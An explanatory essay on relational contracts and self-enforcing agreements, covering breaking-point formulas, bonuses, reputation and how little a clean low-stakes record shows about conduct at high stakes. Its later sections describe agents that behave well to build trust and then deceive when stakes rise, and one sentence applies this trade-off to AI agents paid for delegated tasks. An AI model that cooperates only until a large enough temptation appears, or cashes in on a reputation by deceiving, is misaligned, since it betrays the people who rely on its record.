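# Relational contracts and how large a temptation cooperation can survive

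## Agreements that no court enforces

A relational contract is an agreement that the parties keep because they value the continuing relationship, not because a court would enforce it. Suppose a supplier has promised a manufacturer 1,000 machine parts a month at $10 each, and the two have traded on these terms for years. One month another buyer runs short and offers $16 each, so the supplier could take in an extra $6,000 by diverting the shipment. The $6,000 is the temptation, the extra payoff a party gets now by breaking the agreement. If the supplier breaks the agreement (economists call this reneging or, in games, also defecting), it may lose the manufacturer's later orders. A supplier that cares only about profit will therefore weigh the $6,000 against the value of those orders.

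Firms that have secretly agreed to keep prices high face a similar choice whenever one could win customers by undercutting the others, and so does a government whose ally has just been attacked. Economists call an agreement self-enforcing when every party prefers to keep it at every moment, given what follows a breach. The theory of such agreements explains how cooperation can last without judges or police. It also implies that a large enough one-time gain makes breaking the agreement the better choice, however long the parties have cooperated.

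### Why a court is often no help

The manufacturer in the example could probably sue, because the written order for 1,000 parts at $10 is clear and a missing shipment is easy to prove. Many promises are vaguer. An employment contract may fix the hours of work but rarely lists everything the employee must do in them. *Implicit Contracts, Incentive Compatibility, and Involuntary Unemployment: Thirty Years On* (MacLeod and Malcomson, 2023) attributes this to people's limited ability to foresee contingencies, let alone write them all down. For consumer goods, *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) gives the taste of a hamburger as an example of a quality that is hard to measure.

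Even a precise promise may be hard to prove broken. *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts* (Watson, 2021) distinguishes what the parties observe from what is verifiable, meaning available to an outside enforcer such as a court. A manager may know that an employee idled through the afternoon but have no evidence to show a judge. Rogerson (1981) points out that a legally enforceable contract is unenforceable in practice when litigation is expensive relative to the gains from performance.

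Agreements between countries face a more basic difficulty. A lender can win a judgment against a foreign government, but no one may be able to collect it, and no court can order an army to fight for an ally. Malcomson (2010), in *Relational Incentive Contracts*, mainly discusses supply relationships between firms but holds that the same principles apply to employment and government debt.

Most contracts depend partly on courts and partly on the parties' own incentives. Watson adds that at some level all enforcement is self-enforcement, and that economists treat courts as outside the relationship because leaving the incentives of judges and officials out of the model is convenient.

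### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard model of this problem in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, is the prisoner's dilemma. Two suspects, held separately, each choose whether to confess. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both kept silent than if both confessed. Trade can take the same form. The supplier can send good parts or shoddy ones that look the same on arrival, and the manufacturer can pay in full or withhold part of the price on some pretext. The payoffs below are illustrative and in thousands of dollars.

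| | Manufacturer keeps the agreement | Manufacturer reneges |
|---|---|---|
| **Supplier keeps the agreement** | 3 each | supplier 0, manufacturer 5 |
| **Supplier reneges** | supplier 5, manufacturer 0 | 1 each |

If the manufacturer pays in full, the supplier earns 5 by reneging and 3 by keeping its word. If the manufacturer withholds payment, the supplier earns 1 by reneging and 0 by keeping its word. The supplier earns more by reneging in both cases, and the manufacturer faces the same payoffs. Two self-interested firms that meet only once will therefore both renege and earn 1 each, though they would have earned 3 each if both had kept their word.

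MacLeod and Malcomson reach a similar result in a model of trade where no court can verify the supplier's performance. A buyer who will never deal with the supplier again has no reason to pay a voluntary bonus for good work. A supplier who foresees this would do the minimum, which is worth so little that the two do not trade.

### Playing again

When the same two firms expect to meet again, in what game theorists call a repeated game, each can make its conduct depend on what the other has done. The simplest plan of this kind is grim trigger, in which a firm cooperates until the first breach and never cooperates again.

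Whether that threat deters anyone depends on what the firms would lose. Suppose each firm earns 3 per period by cooperating and could earn 1 by dealing with someone else. The 1 is its outside option, what a party gets if the relationship ends. Each firm therefore gains 2 per period from cooperating, and their combined gain of 4 is the relationship surplus. Firms value future gains less than present ones. The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a party gives to a payoff one period ahead. It combines patience with the chance that the relationship continues. A firm that values a dollar next month at 95 cents today, and sees a 95 percent chance of still trading then, has a δ of about 0.9.

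A firm with a δ of 0.9 whose partner plays grim trigger gains 2 by reneging today, since it earns 5 instead of 3, but loses 2 in every later period. Weighted by 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on, those losses add up to 18, so the firm does much better by keeping the agreement. A firm with a δ of 0.4 would value the same losses at about 1.3, so it would renege.

Game theorists call the general version of this result the folk theorem. When δ is close enough to 1, the parties can sustain any pattern of cooperation that leaves each better off than the one-shot outcome. Cooperation is then possible but not guaranteed, because reneging in every round is also an equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by changing its plan alone. *Implicit Contracts, Incentive Compatibility, and Involuntary Unemployment* (MacLeod and Malcomson, 1989) describes a labour market with this property. Firms and workers who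 do not believe that others will keep their side of a bargain never make one, even when both would profit.

Grim trigger also troubled theorists for some time because, after a breach, both parties would gain by forgetting it and resuming cooperation. If both expect to do so, the threat of ending cooperation deters neither. In their 2023 retrospective, MacLeod and Malcomson credit van Damme (1989) with a solution for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. After a breach, the parties keep cooperating, but on new terms that give the victim all the future gains. The party that reneged is no better off than if the relationship had ended, and the victim has no reason to forgive the breach.

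### Known and unknown endings

All this assumes that another round is always possible. If the two firms instead know they will trade exactly ten times, cooperation fails from the start. In the tenth round neither has any future business to protect, so both renege, as they would if they traded only once. In the ninth, both know that the tenth will go badly whatever they do now, so they renege then too. The same reasoning applies to the eighth round, the seventh, and so on back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction. MacLeod and Malcomson gave the firm and the worker in their 1989 model infinite lives to avoid it.

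The argument that cooperation unravels from a known last round depends on the one-shot game having a single equilibrium, as the prisoner's dilemma does. If the game has a better and a worse equilibrium, the parties can reward good conduct by playing the better one at the end, and cooperation can survive. Salmi (2024) cites Benoit and Krishna (1985) for this case.

Backward induction cannot start if the players don't know which round will be the last. In Salmi's game, each player has a constant chance of leaving after any round, and the game ends as soon as either leaves. A player who knows when she will leave shirks in her last round. If neither player knows, the game is mathematically the same as one that goes on forever, with a discount factor equal to the chance that both are still present in the next round. If each independently has a 95 percent chance of staying, the discount factor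 is 0.95 squared, or about 0.9.

Uncertainty about which round will be the last can sustain cooperation only if the chance of another round stays high. If that chance falls towards zero over time, there comes a point after which future cooperation is never worth more than the gain from cheating. The backward reasoning can start from that point, even though no round is certain to be the last.

### How the idea developed

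Watson traces the term "relational contract" to legal scholars, who noticed how often long-term partners manage without the courts, and the underlying mathematics to game theorists of the late 1950s. For *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (1963), one of the main early legal works, Stewart Macaulay, who taught law at the University of Wisconsin, interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms. He found that companies often traded without an enforceable contract and hardly noticed. Buyer and seller would each send a form with its own terms on the back. The terms conflicted, but both sides filed the forms and went ahead with the deal. One packaging maker audited a few days' orders from 1953 and found that in 75 percent of them it had either reached no agreement on terms or formed no contract at all.

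These companies didn't often sue either. Macaulay asked 12 purchasing agents and ten sales managers about contract disputes, and none had been involved in a case that went through trial. One purchasing agent said that when something comes up you get the other man on the telephone, because "one must behave decently" to stay in business. Sellers wanted repeat orders, and they knew that purchasing agents gossiped. Buyers also had reason to behave well, because sellers rationed goods during the shortages after the Second World War, and a buyer without goodwill could expect to go short.

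Some businesses did turn to the courts or insist on tight contracts. Macaulay thought that perhaps the most common contract case businesses took to the appeal courts was that of a dealer whose franchise a manufacturer had terminated. The relationship was already over, so the dealer had no future business to lose by suing. Two sales managers at makers of special industrial machines told him that they took no chances with loose agreements, because a single machine tied up so much of their firm's capital. Yet he also met businessmen who relied on a handshake when the risks were serious. Macaulay warned that his sample might mislead, since it included many machinery makers and no producers of food or textiles, and Klein and Leffler later called his evidence on non-legal sanctions sketchy. His interviews establish that businesses relied on their relationships, but he did not measure what firms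 would have gained by reneging, so we cannot tell how large a temptation those relationships could survive.

In *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, Telser (1980) proposed that a party ends an agreement exactly when its gain from stopping now exceeds the present value of what it expects from continuing. No outsider decides whether there has been a violation or sets damages. Telser applied this rule to the prices that keep a buyer and a seller trading, and to the conditions under which a group of sellers would do better to compete than to collude. His later book chapter of the same title (Telser, 1987) opens with Machiavelli's advice that a prudent ruler should not keep faith when doing so would be against his interest.

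Klein and Leffler showed that good information alone does not keep sellers honest. They assumed that managers place no value on honesty for its own sake, that no government enforces promises about quality, and that every customer learns at once of any cheating and never trusts the firm again. A firm still cheats under these assumptions if competition has driven its price down to its costs, because the future sales it would lose bring in no profit. Customers who want high quality must therefore pay a premium large enough that the lost future profit outweighs the one-time gain from passing off poor goods as fine ones. Klein and Leffler found an early version of this idea in Adam Smith, who had explained the high wages of goldsmiths by the precious metals in their care.

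*The Existence of Self-Enforcing Implicit Contracts* (Bull, 1987) applied the argument to employment within a firm. A worker's career has an end, so cooperation ought to unravel by backward induction, but the firm continues after the worker leaves. According to MacLeod and Malcomson, an agreement can hold as long as each generation of workers learns enough about how the firm treated the one before. In Bull's model, the agreement is sustained by the employer's reputation among its own staff, not its standing in the wider labour market.

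MacLeod and Malcomson's 1989 paper gave a complete account of which agreements between a firm and a worker can be self-enforcing when courts can verify only payments and whether the worker is employed. A bonus that the firm could legally refuse to pay can still motivate the worker, provided that the two gain enough in total from staying together. How they divide the gain does not affect whether the agreement can hold. If most of it goes to the firm, the firm has much to lose by withholding the bonus, so the worker can count on receiving it. Severance pay does not help an agreement hold, because it only moves money from one party to the other.

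The numerical example above held the temptation at 2 in every period, but trade is seldom so regular. Macaulay reported a suggestion by the legal scholar Soia Mentschikoff that buyers wrongly reject goods only when prices have dropped and they can get similar goods for less elsewhere. In a shortage, sellers are tempted by higher offers instead. The parts supplier may turn down $16 apiece month after month and then receive an offer of $160, worth an extra $150,000 on a single shipment. The agreement may not survive that offer, because the manufacturer's future orders are worth no more than they were the month before.

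## The condition for an agreement to enforce itself

The supplier with the $150,000 offer has to compare one payment now with a stream of smaller payments later. Let s be the amount by which its profit in each period exceeds its outside option, and D the temptation. If the supplier turns the offer down, it goes on earning the extra s in every later period. The first of those payments is worth δs today, the second δ²s, the third δ³s and so on. Call their total X. A period from now the supplier will again have a stream worth X ahead of it, so X equals next period's s plus another X, both discounted once:

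X = δs + δX, which gives X = δs/(1 − δ).

Reneging brings in D and forfeits X. A supplier that cares only about profit therefore keeps the agreement only if

D ≤ δs/(1 − δ).

This is the self-enforcement constraint, and the largest temptation that satisfies it is the agreement's breaking point. The breaking point equals one period's surplus multiplied by δ/(1 − δ), which converts that surplus into the value of all the later ones. With a surplus of 10 per period and a δ of 0.95, it is 10 × 0.95/0.05, or 190. Raising δ by only 0.04, to 0.99, raises the fraction from 19 to 99 and the breaking point to 990.

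If the monthly discount factor δ is 0.95, the supplier would need a surplus of about $7,900 a month to turn down the $150,000, which is hard to imagine on monthly sales of $10,000. At 0.99 it would need about $1,500, and a good customer might well be worth that much. An outsider who cannot tell whether δ is 0.95 or 0.99 therefore cannot say whether the agreement will hold. The length of the past relationship is not part of the condition, so twenty years of trade matter only if they have raised the surplus or made the parties more confident of trading again next month.

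The formula assumes that the victim always notices a breach and then ends the relationship for good. In Malcomson's handbook chapter, the buyer checks quality only some of the time. The supplier loses nothing when a breach goes unnoticed, so if the buyer checks half the shipments, the breaking point falls by half, from 190 to 95. The breaking point would rise if the victim could retaliate in a way that hurt more than the loss of trade. The formula also assumes that the victim can still punish after the breach, but some breaches make that impossible.

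### Why the joint surplus matters

So far only one party has been tempted, but in Malcomson's basic model both are. The buyer pays a fixed price, the supplier chooses how good a job to do, and the buyer then decides whether to pay a bonus that no court would enforce. The supplier can save money by doing the job badly, and the buyer by withholding the bonus.

Suppose a proper job costs the supplier 100 more than a bad one, δ is 0.95, and the relationship surplus is 10 per period, of which the supplier gets 2 and the buyer 8. The supplier's future surplus is worth 38 and the buyer's 152. With no bonus, the supplier would do a bad job, because 100 is more than 38. Now suppose the buyer pays part of the price as a bonus after good work and lowers the fixed price by the same amount, so each earns what it did before. A supplier who does a bad job now loses the bonus as well as the 38, so a bonus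 of at least 62 is enough to make it do a proper job. The buyer will pay any bonus up to 152, so the agreement can enforce itself with any bonus between 62 and 152.

If the supplier got 8 and the buyer 2, the supplier would do the job properly without a bonus. As in MacLeod and Malcomson's 1989 model, the division of the surplus affects which payments work, but not whether any do. The supplier's condition is that the cost minus the bonus is no larger than its future surplus, and the buyer's is that the bonus is no larger than its own future surplus. When Malcomson adds the two conditions, the bonus cancels, so the cost of a proper job must be no larger than the parties' combined future surplus, here 190. Changing the fixed price moves surplus from one party to the other, so it can take slack from a party with more reason to be honest than it needs and give it to one with too little.

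Malcomson stresses that this adding-up requires the parties to be risk-neutral, meaning they value a gamble at its average payoff. They also need enough cash to make the payments. A small supplier that cannot accept a low fixed price while it waits for a bonus may have to renege even when the joint surplus is large enough.

Levin (2003) expressed the constraint as a limit on pay. The buyer is most tempted to break the agreement when it owes the largest bonus, and the supplier is most tempted when it owes the buyer money, such as a refund for poor work. Neither will pay more than its own future surplus is worth, so the gap between the highest and lowest payments they can promise is at most δ/(1 − δ) times the joint surplus over their outside options. In the example, the gap can be up to 190. The parties could agree on a bonus of 100 for good work and a refund of 90 for bad work, but they could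 not credibly promise 190 for each.

Levin also showed that the best contract can often be stationary, meaning that the same terms, including the rule that links payment to performance, apply in every period. A risk-neutral supplier is indifferent between better terms next year and a bonus of equal value today, so the buyer can settle each period's rewards in cash. The two can then start the next period with the terms that give them the largest joint surplus, whatever happened in the last one.

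### What a binding constraint does to the agreement

In Malcomson's model, the parties reach the efficient level of quality if the surplus is large enough to support it. Otherwise they settle for a lower level, at which the constraint holds exactly, because any slack would let them raise quality a little and share the gain.

Levin found that the limit on pay also makes contracts rigid. Suppose the cost of careful work varies from month to month and only the supplier knows it. The parties would gain most if the supplier did more when its costs were low and less when they were high. But the buyer would then have to pay noticeably more for better work, or the supplier would claim every month that its costs were high. A wide range of quality therefore needs a wide range of pay, which the limit may rule out. It may then be best for the supplier to provide the same inefficient level of effort whatever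 its costs.

When the buyer can see results but not effort, Levin's optimal contract has two levels of pay, one for results above a cutoff and one for results below it. The limit applies to the gap between the highest and lowest payments, so the strongest incentive comes from using the whole gap at the cutoff. If only the buyer can judge the results, it could avoid paying the bonus by calling good work bad. The contract deals with this by ending the relationship after poor performance, so the buyer loses too.

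Tightening the constraint can also destroy an agreement suddenly. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, modelled a firm that promises a worker a bonus for a contribution that only the two of them can assess. A contribution is worth 1 to the firm, and a bonus of 1 would induce the right effort. They measured impatience by a discount rate r instead of a discount factor δ, which is equivalent because δ/(1 − δ) equals 1/r. In their numerical example, the firm can credibly promise the full bonus at a discount rate of 5 percent, about 0.89 at 7 percent, and nothing at 10 percent.

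On their formula, the bonus falls to about half at a rate of 8.5 percent, and just above that rate no bonus is credible. A smaller bonus tempts the firm less, but it also draws less effort from the worker, which lowers the profit the firm would lose by reneging. Below a certain size, cutting the bonus further makes the firm's promise less credible. A small rise in impatience can therefore end an agreement that was working reasonably well. So can a small rise in what the worker could earn elsewhere, because the firm has to match it and then has less profit to lose by reneging.

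### Temptations that vary

In these examples the temptation is the same in every period. Suppose instead that it is usually small, but has a 1 percent chance in each period of exceeding the breaking point. The agreement then has about an even chance of breaking within 69 periods. About 37 percent of such agreements (0.99^100) would last 100 periods, even if the people in them were no more honest than those whose agreements broke.

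If the parties foresee the breakdown, they have less to lose today. Each period's surplus arrives only if the agreement survives until then, so the effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.99, or 0.9405. The breaking point therefore falls from 190 to about 158.

The figure of 158 leaves out what the party might itself gain by reneging later. Suppose the large temptations are offers of 200. If one party receives all of them, it loses nothing from them and its breaking point is about 192, while its partner has less to lose. If each party is equally likely to receive the offer, and one's gain from reneging equals the other's loss, the expected gains and losses cancel and 158 is the right figure for both.

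The lower breaking point may cause further breaches. Suppose that offers of 200, 170 and 140 each arrive in 1 percent of periods, and that all other temptations are small. If the parties expected no breakdown, the breaking point would be 190, and only the offer of 200 would exceed it. But both parties expect that offer to cause a breach, which lowers the breaking point to 158, so the offer of 170 would cause a breach too. The chance of breakdown then rises to 2 percent per period, which lowers the breaking point to 135, so the offer of 140 would also cause a breach. This lowers the breaking point to 117, where the process stops because all other temptations are smaller. The chance that the agreement lasts 100 periods is now about 5 percent.

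How far the unravelling goes depends on how many temptations lie just below each new breaking point. If there were none between 158 and 190, it would stop at once. If there were many at every level below 190, it could continue until neither party had reason to keep the agreement even in a quiet month. Two relationships with the same surplus and equally patient parties may therefore differ greatly in how large a temptation they can survive.

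*Why Hold-Ups Occur* (Klein, 1996) defines the self-enforcing range of a relationship as the market conditions under which both parties prefer to honor their agreement. A hold-up, in which one party exploits the other's dependence to extract better terms, occurs when conditions change enough to move the relationship outside that range. On this view, a party can cooperate for years and then turn on its partner without having changed its character or hidden its intentions, though hidden motives are another possible explanation.

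Klein's main example is the supply of car bodies to General Motors by Fisher Body. In his account, which Malcomson summarises, the two signed a ten-year exclusive agreement in 1919, under which General Motors would pay Fisher's variable cost plus 17.6 percent. The arrangement worked well until 1924. General Motors then wanted many more bodies, which made the 17.6 percent very expensive, and Fisher refused to build plants near the General Motors assembly lines. General Motors eventually took Fisher over. Klein's *Fisher–General Motors and the Nature of the Firm* attributes the breakdown to an unexpected surge in demand, which pushed the contract outside the self-enforcing range and led Fisher to take advantage of General Motors' legal duty to buy from it.

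Other economists dispute this history, and Malcomson raises a theoretical objection to part of it. A body plant next to an assembly line would have saved transport costs and left Fisher farther from other customers. Both effects should have made the agreement easier to sustain. The surge in demand fits the theory better, because it raised what Fisher could immediately gain from the contract's terms.

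Parties may knowingly accept an agreement that will not survive bad conditions. Malcomson describes a model by Ramey and Watson (1997) in which a buyer decides how much to invest in a relationship before it knows how easy the supplier's work will be to monitor. A large investment makes the relationship valuable enough to survive either outcome, while a smaller one lets it survive only if monitoring turns out to be easy. When difficult monitoring is unlikely enough, the buyer does better with the smaller investment, even though the relationship will end if monitoring proves difficult. Ramey and Watson call this a fragile contract and find that such contracts may become more common when new partners are easier to find.

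### Ways to relax the constraint

Parties can help their agreement survive a large temptation by reducing the temptation, most simply by trading less while it is high. Suppose the supplier owes 100 units, its breaking point is 190, and a shortage lets it earn an extra 2.50 per unit elsewhere. The temptation is 250, so the supplier will divert the shipment. If the manufacturer reduces its order to 76 units for that month, the temptation falls to 190 and the supplier delivers. A cartel can do something similar in a boom by agreeing on a lower price, so that its members gain less by undercutting one another. The parties lose the surplus on the trade they give up. If shortages are common, this loss lowers the average surplus and with it the breaking point.

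A windfall may also be large enough to share. If going without one month's parts would cost the manufacturer $20,000, it can let the supplier accept the $150,000 offer for them in return for $40,000. Both are then better off than if the supplier had delivered. The supplier could still sell the parts and keep the $40,000, but its temptation is now $40,000 instead of $150,000. At a δ of 0.95, it needs a surplus of about $2,100 a month to resist, down from $7,900.

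When the manufacturer cannot do without the parts, it can pay the supplier to stay. Suppose each firm has a surplus of 10 per period and a δ of 0.95, and the supplier receives an offer worth an extra 250. The supplier's future surplus is worth only 190. The manufacturer could pay it 60 at once, or raise the supplier's share from 10 to 15 in every later period, which makes the supplier's future surplus worth 285. Either promise is credible, because the manufacturer still gains from the relationship. The two firms' combined future surplus is worth 380, so together they could withstand a temptation of up to that amount.

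Thomas and Worrall (2010), in *Dynamic Relational Contracts with Credit Constraints*, study agreements of this second kind. They call them non-stationary because the terms change over time to favour whichever party is currently more tempted to renege. If both parties could always settle in cash, such changes would add nothing, for the reason Levin gave. The changes help when a party has no cash and can offer only better terms in the future.

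Thomas and Worrall also explain why it can help to pay people late, which they call back-loading. Suppose the supplier would normally earn a surplus of 10 every period, worth 200 at the start. The manufacturer could instead give it no surplus for the first ten periods and 16.7 every period after that. This is also worth 200 at the start, so a risk-neutral supplier does not mind. But the supplier now always has more surplus to look forward to. Its breaking point is 200 in the first period and rises to 317 by the tenth, whereas it would stay at 190 under level payments.

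The manufacturer has to keep its side of the agreement too. Once the late payments begin, its surplus is only 3.3 per period and its breaking point falls from 190 to 63. The two breaking points still add up to 380. Back-loading therefore works best when the party that pays later can commit to paying, perhaps through a formal pension or a reputation with many suppliers. If neither party can commit, Thomas and Worrall find that at most one of them should have its rewards delayed. After a finite time, the agreement then settles into a stationary phase in which the joint surplus is as large as the constraints allow. If full efficiency is still out of reach in that phase, both parties invest too little and both are on the verge of reneging.

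Their later paper, *Dynamic Relational Contracts under Complete Information* (Thomas and Worrall, 2014), gives probation as an example from employment. In a model by Fong and Li, a firm that keeps most of the surplus starts a worker on the lowest possible wage and relies on the threat of dismissal. Later it drops the threat and raises the wage. The paper also considers parties who dislike risk and want the agreement to insure them. They may permanently hold one party's investment below the efficient level, because a larger investment would give the other party more to seize by walking away.

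Formal penalties reduce the gain from reneging. If a court would make the supplier pay 50 for a missing shipment, reneging is worth 50 less and the breaking point rises from 190 to 240, provided that the penalty does not change what the parties would earn after a breach. A legal contract can help even if the court cannot observe everything that matters. Malcomson considers one that pays for some measurable part of the supplier's output. A supplier who does a bad job then loses some of the legal payment too, so the informal bonus has to provide less of the incentive. Writing the bonus itself into the contract would be a mistake, because the buyer could no longer vary it with the qualities that a court cannot see.

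Klein treats the threat of lost future business as a limited resource that firms write contracts to economise on. Some terms control behaviour directly. Others shift future gains towards the party likely to be most tempted under the market conditions the firms expect. These terms can do harm if conditions turn out differently. The Fisher contract's price formula and exclusivity clause supported the relationship at the volumes the parties had foreseen, but at much larger volumes they gave Fisher a way to exploit its customer.

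### When formal contracts undermine relational ones

Better formal contracts can also weaken a relational contract, because the parties lose less if the relational one breaks down. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1994) showed that a sufficiently effective formal contract can rule out every relational contract, including some that would otherwise have worked perfectly.

Firms sometimes pay for the wrong thing because it is easy to measure. Sears, the American retailer, paid the mechanics in its car-repair shops according to the profit on the repairs that customers authorised, and mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary repairs. A supervisor can often judge aspects of good work that a formula doesn't measure. Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment, paid piece rates plus a bonus for qualities such as cooperation and dependability, which management assessed. In a typical year,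 the bonus made up half of a worker's pay. But a firm can always claim that the work was poor and keep the bonus.

In their model a firm can pay both an objective bonus, which depends on a measure that a court can enforce, and a subjective bonus, which depends on the firm's unenforceable judgement of the worker's true contribution. If the firm withholds the subjective bonus, the worker never trusts its judgement again but will still work for the objective one. The firm therefore loses only the difference between its profit with both bonuses and its profit with the objective bonus alone. As the objective measure improves, that difference shrinks, until the firm would rather renege on any subjective bonus than pay it.

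Applying their formulas to the numbers behind one of their graphs shows how much profit a firm can lose this way. With no objective measure, a firm with a discount rate of 8 percent can credibly promise a subjective bonus of about 0.69 and earns about 0.056 per period. If the firm has an objective measure just good enough that no subjective bonus is credible, it earns only about 0.023 per period from the formal contract that remains. The firm would be better off without the measure, because then it could not fall back on a formal contract after breaking its word.

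The effect reverses when the objective measure is so distorted that a firm relying on it alone would lose money. A firm that reneges must then shut down. Improving the measure raises the value of the relationship without raising the firm's payoff after it reneges, so the firm can promise a larger subjective bonus.

These results depend on what happens after a breach. Baker and colleagues assume that trust is permanently lost but formal contracts work as well as before. *Relational Contracting, Negotiation, and External Enforcement* (Watson, Miller and Olsen, 2020) assumes instead that the parties can renegotiate everything in each period, and that they keep combining formal and informal incentives even after one of them has cheated. In this model, better external enforcement always helps self-enforcement.

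The contract that Watson and his colleagues find optimal usually has terms that change over time. In their example of a manager and a worker, it sets mild monitoring for the current period and intense monitoring for all later ones. When the next period comes, the two renegotiate and return to mild monitoring. The harsh terms take effect only if they fail to agree, but that prospect gives them a stronger incentive to behave well today. The economists compare this to organisations that have strict written rules about attendance but routinely let employees bend them. Whether a new legal remedy strengthens or weakens a particular agreement therefore depends on whether the parties could rebuild their cooperation after a breach or would have to rely on the courts alone.

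## What a good record at low stakes shows

In the examples so far, the parties knew each other's surplus and discount factor, so each could work out how large a temptation the other would resist. In practice a manufacturer sees only what its supplier has done. Suppose the supplier has delivered 1,000 parts every month for ten years, while other buyers offered at most $2 a part more. The manufacturer can conclude that the supplier's breaking point was at least $2,000 in those months, but can't tell how much higher it was. It has learned very little about what the supplier would do if someone offered $150 a part more.

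### Counting clean rounds

Suppose the manufacturer is 90 percent sure that a new partner is trustworthy, meaning that the partner would keep the agreement at any stakes likely to arise. An untrustworthy partner would keep it at low stakes but break it if the stakes were high enough. The manufacturer and its new partner then trade 100 times at low stakes without a breach.

The manufacturer starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the partner is trustworthy. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, multiplies those odds by the chance that a trustworthy partner would have produced this record, divided by the chance that an untrustworthy one would have. Both would have cooperated every time, so the ratio is 1, and after 100 good rounds the manufacturer should still be 90 percent sure that the partner is trustworthy.

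If an untrustworthy partner slips in 1 percent of low-stakes rounds, a clean record is slightly informative. The chance that such a partner gets through 100 rounds without a slip is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. A clean record over those rounds therefore raises the odds that the partner is trustworthy from 9 to 1 to about 25 to 1, which puts the manufacturer's confidence at 96 percent. Cooperation in a single round where an untrustworthy partner would renege 63 percent of the time would have raised the manufacturer's confidence just as much. Cooperation in five rounds where such a partner would renege half the time would have raised it to 99.7 percent.

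The result depends heavily on the assumed slip rate of 1 percent. If untrustworthy partners slip in 0.1 percent of rounds, 100 clean rounds raise the manufacturer's confidence only to 91 percent, but if they slip in 5 percent, the same record raises it above 99.9 percent. The manufacturer cannot learn this rate from the clean record. It would need to know how other partners behaved at low stakes before they reneged at high ones.

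As a rule of thumb, 100 trials without a failure make a failure rate above 3 percent unlikely. This assumes that future trials will resemble past ones, as they do when one machine makes batches of the same part. The assumption fails for a partner who can choose when to renege, because a record of low-stakes rounds doesn't include the rounds where reneging is most tempting. The partner may not even be planning to renege. Some people would break their word for a large enough gain but have never been offered one, and they may sincerely believe that they would always keep their word.

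### Why an enemy tells the truth

Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models someone who behaves well in order to deceive later. An informed sender, who may be a friend or an enemy, repeatedly reports to a receiver, who must decide whether to act on each report. The stakes vary at random from one period to the next, and the receiver can judge the sender only by his conduct. An enemy gains when the receiver acts on a lie, but he loses his influence if the lie is discovered. He therefore tells the truth when the stakes are low and lies when they are high enough, which Sobel calls cashing in on a reputation.

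Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, give a five-period example. In each period a board must fill a post, such as the chair of a trade union club. A safe candidate is worth 0.5 per period to the board. An abler candidate is worth 1 if he follows the board's preferred policy and 0 if he follows the opposite one. The board thinks there is a one-in-three chance that he shares its aims. If it were hiring for only one period, it would choose the safe candidate.

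An able candidate who opposes the board's aims gets 2 per period in the post if he follows the board's policy and 3 if he follows his own. Out of the post he gets 1. In the equilibrium that Salonen and Wiberg describe, he acts exactly like an ally for three periods. In the fourth he follows the board's policy with probability one half, and in the fifth he follows his own if the board still employs him.

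After three good periods, the board still thinks there is only a one in three chance that he is an ally, because an opponent would have behaved the same way. A fourth good period raises the chance to one half, because an opponent would have failed that test half the time. The board still does well to hire him, since it can expect about 4.2 over the five periods, against 2.5 from the safe candidate. So a record may be worthless as evidence of someone's motives even though the relationship that produced it was worth having.

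The opponent behaves well only because the temptation is the same in every period. On Salonen and Wiberg's numbers, his reputation is worth 4 to him after the first period, 3 after the second, 2 after the third and 1 after the fourth. He would refuse a surprise chance to gain an extra 3.5 by betraying the board in the first period, but he would take it in the third. The board sees the same conduct in both periods and cannot tell that the largest temptation he would resist has fallen by half.

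The example follows Kreps and Wilson's reasoning about games with a known last round in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982). Backward induction leaves no room for reputation in such games if everyone is certain of everyone else's payoffs. Kreps and Wilson showed that even a very small doubt about those payoffs can make a reputation worth protecting until the last few rounds, provided the game is long enough. *The Confidence Game* (2026) applies a similar trade-off between immediate reward and later reputation to AI agents that earn a payment whenever someone delegates a task to them.

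### When to spend a hidden advantage

*The Rational Timing of Surprise* (Axelrod, 1979), published six years before Sobel's paper, examines when a deceiver should act. An intelligence service that has turned an enemy spy can use him to pass on one important lie, but the lie will probably expose him. If the service waits for a more important occasion, the enemy may discover him first. Axelrod treats cracked codes and new weapons as the same problem. He shows that the best policy in his model is to wait until the stakes reach a certain threshold and then act.

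Axelrod illustrated the rule with a dice game in which a player decides after each roll whether to stop. A player who always stops at the first roll wins $7 on average. Waiting for a three or more raises the average to $8.25, but waiting for a five or more lowers it to $6, and holding out for a six loses $3 on average. These averages follow if each roll costs $3.50 and the player collects $3 for every point on the final roll. A higher threshold improves the final roll on average but means paying for more rolls, so a moderate threshold earns the most.

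Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted the model to secret flaws in an opponent's software. They describe a resource by two probabilities. Persistence, P, is the chance that it will still work next period if its owner does not use it now, and stealth, S, is the chance that it will still work if he does. Let p be the chance that the stakes in a given period reach the owner's threshold, and G the average gain when they do. The value V of the resource is then

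V = p(G + δSV) + (1 − p)δPV.

If the owner uses the resource at stakes s, he gains s now and keeps a future worth δSV, whereas waiting leaves him a future worth δPV, so he should use it when s is at least δ(P − S)V. Like the self-enforcement constraint, this condition compares an immediate gain with the discounted value of what the act puts at risk. But Axelrod and Iliev's attacker earns nothing from good behaviour, so his only reason to hold back is that he may want to attack later.

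The table gives the best threshold for a δ of 0.9 when six levels of stakes are equally likely. The first four rows come from Axelrod and Iliev, and the last two apply their formula to a resource that never expires but works only once.

| Possible stakes | Persistence | Stealth | Use the resource when stakes are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 1 or more |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 or more |
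| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 3 or more |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 or more |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1 | 0 | 5 or more |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 | 1 | 0 | 32 |

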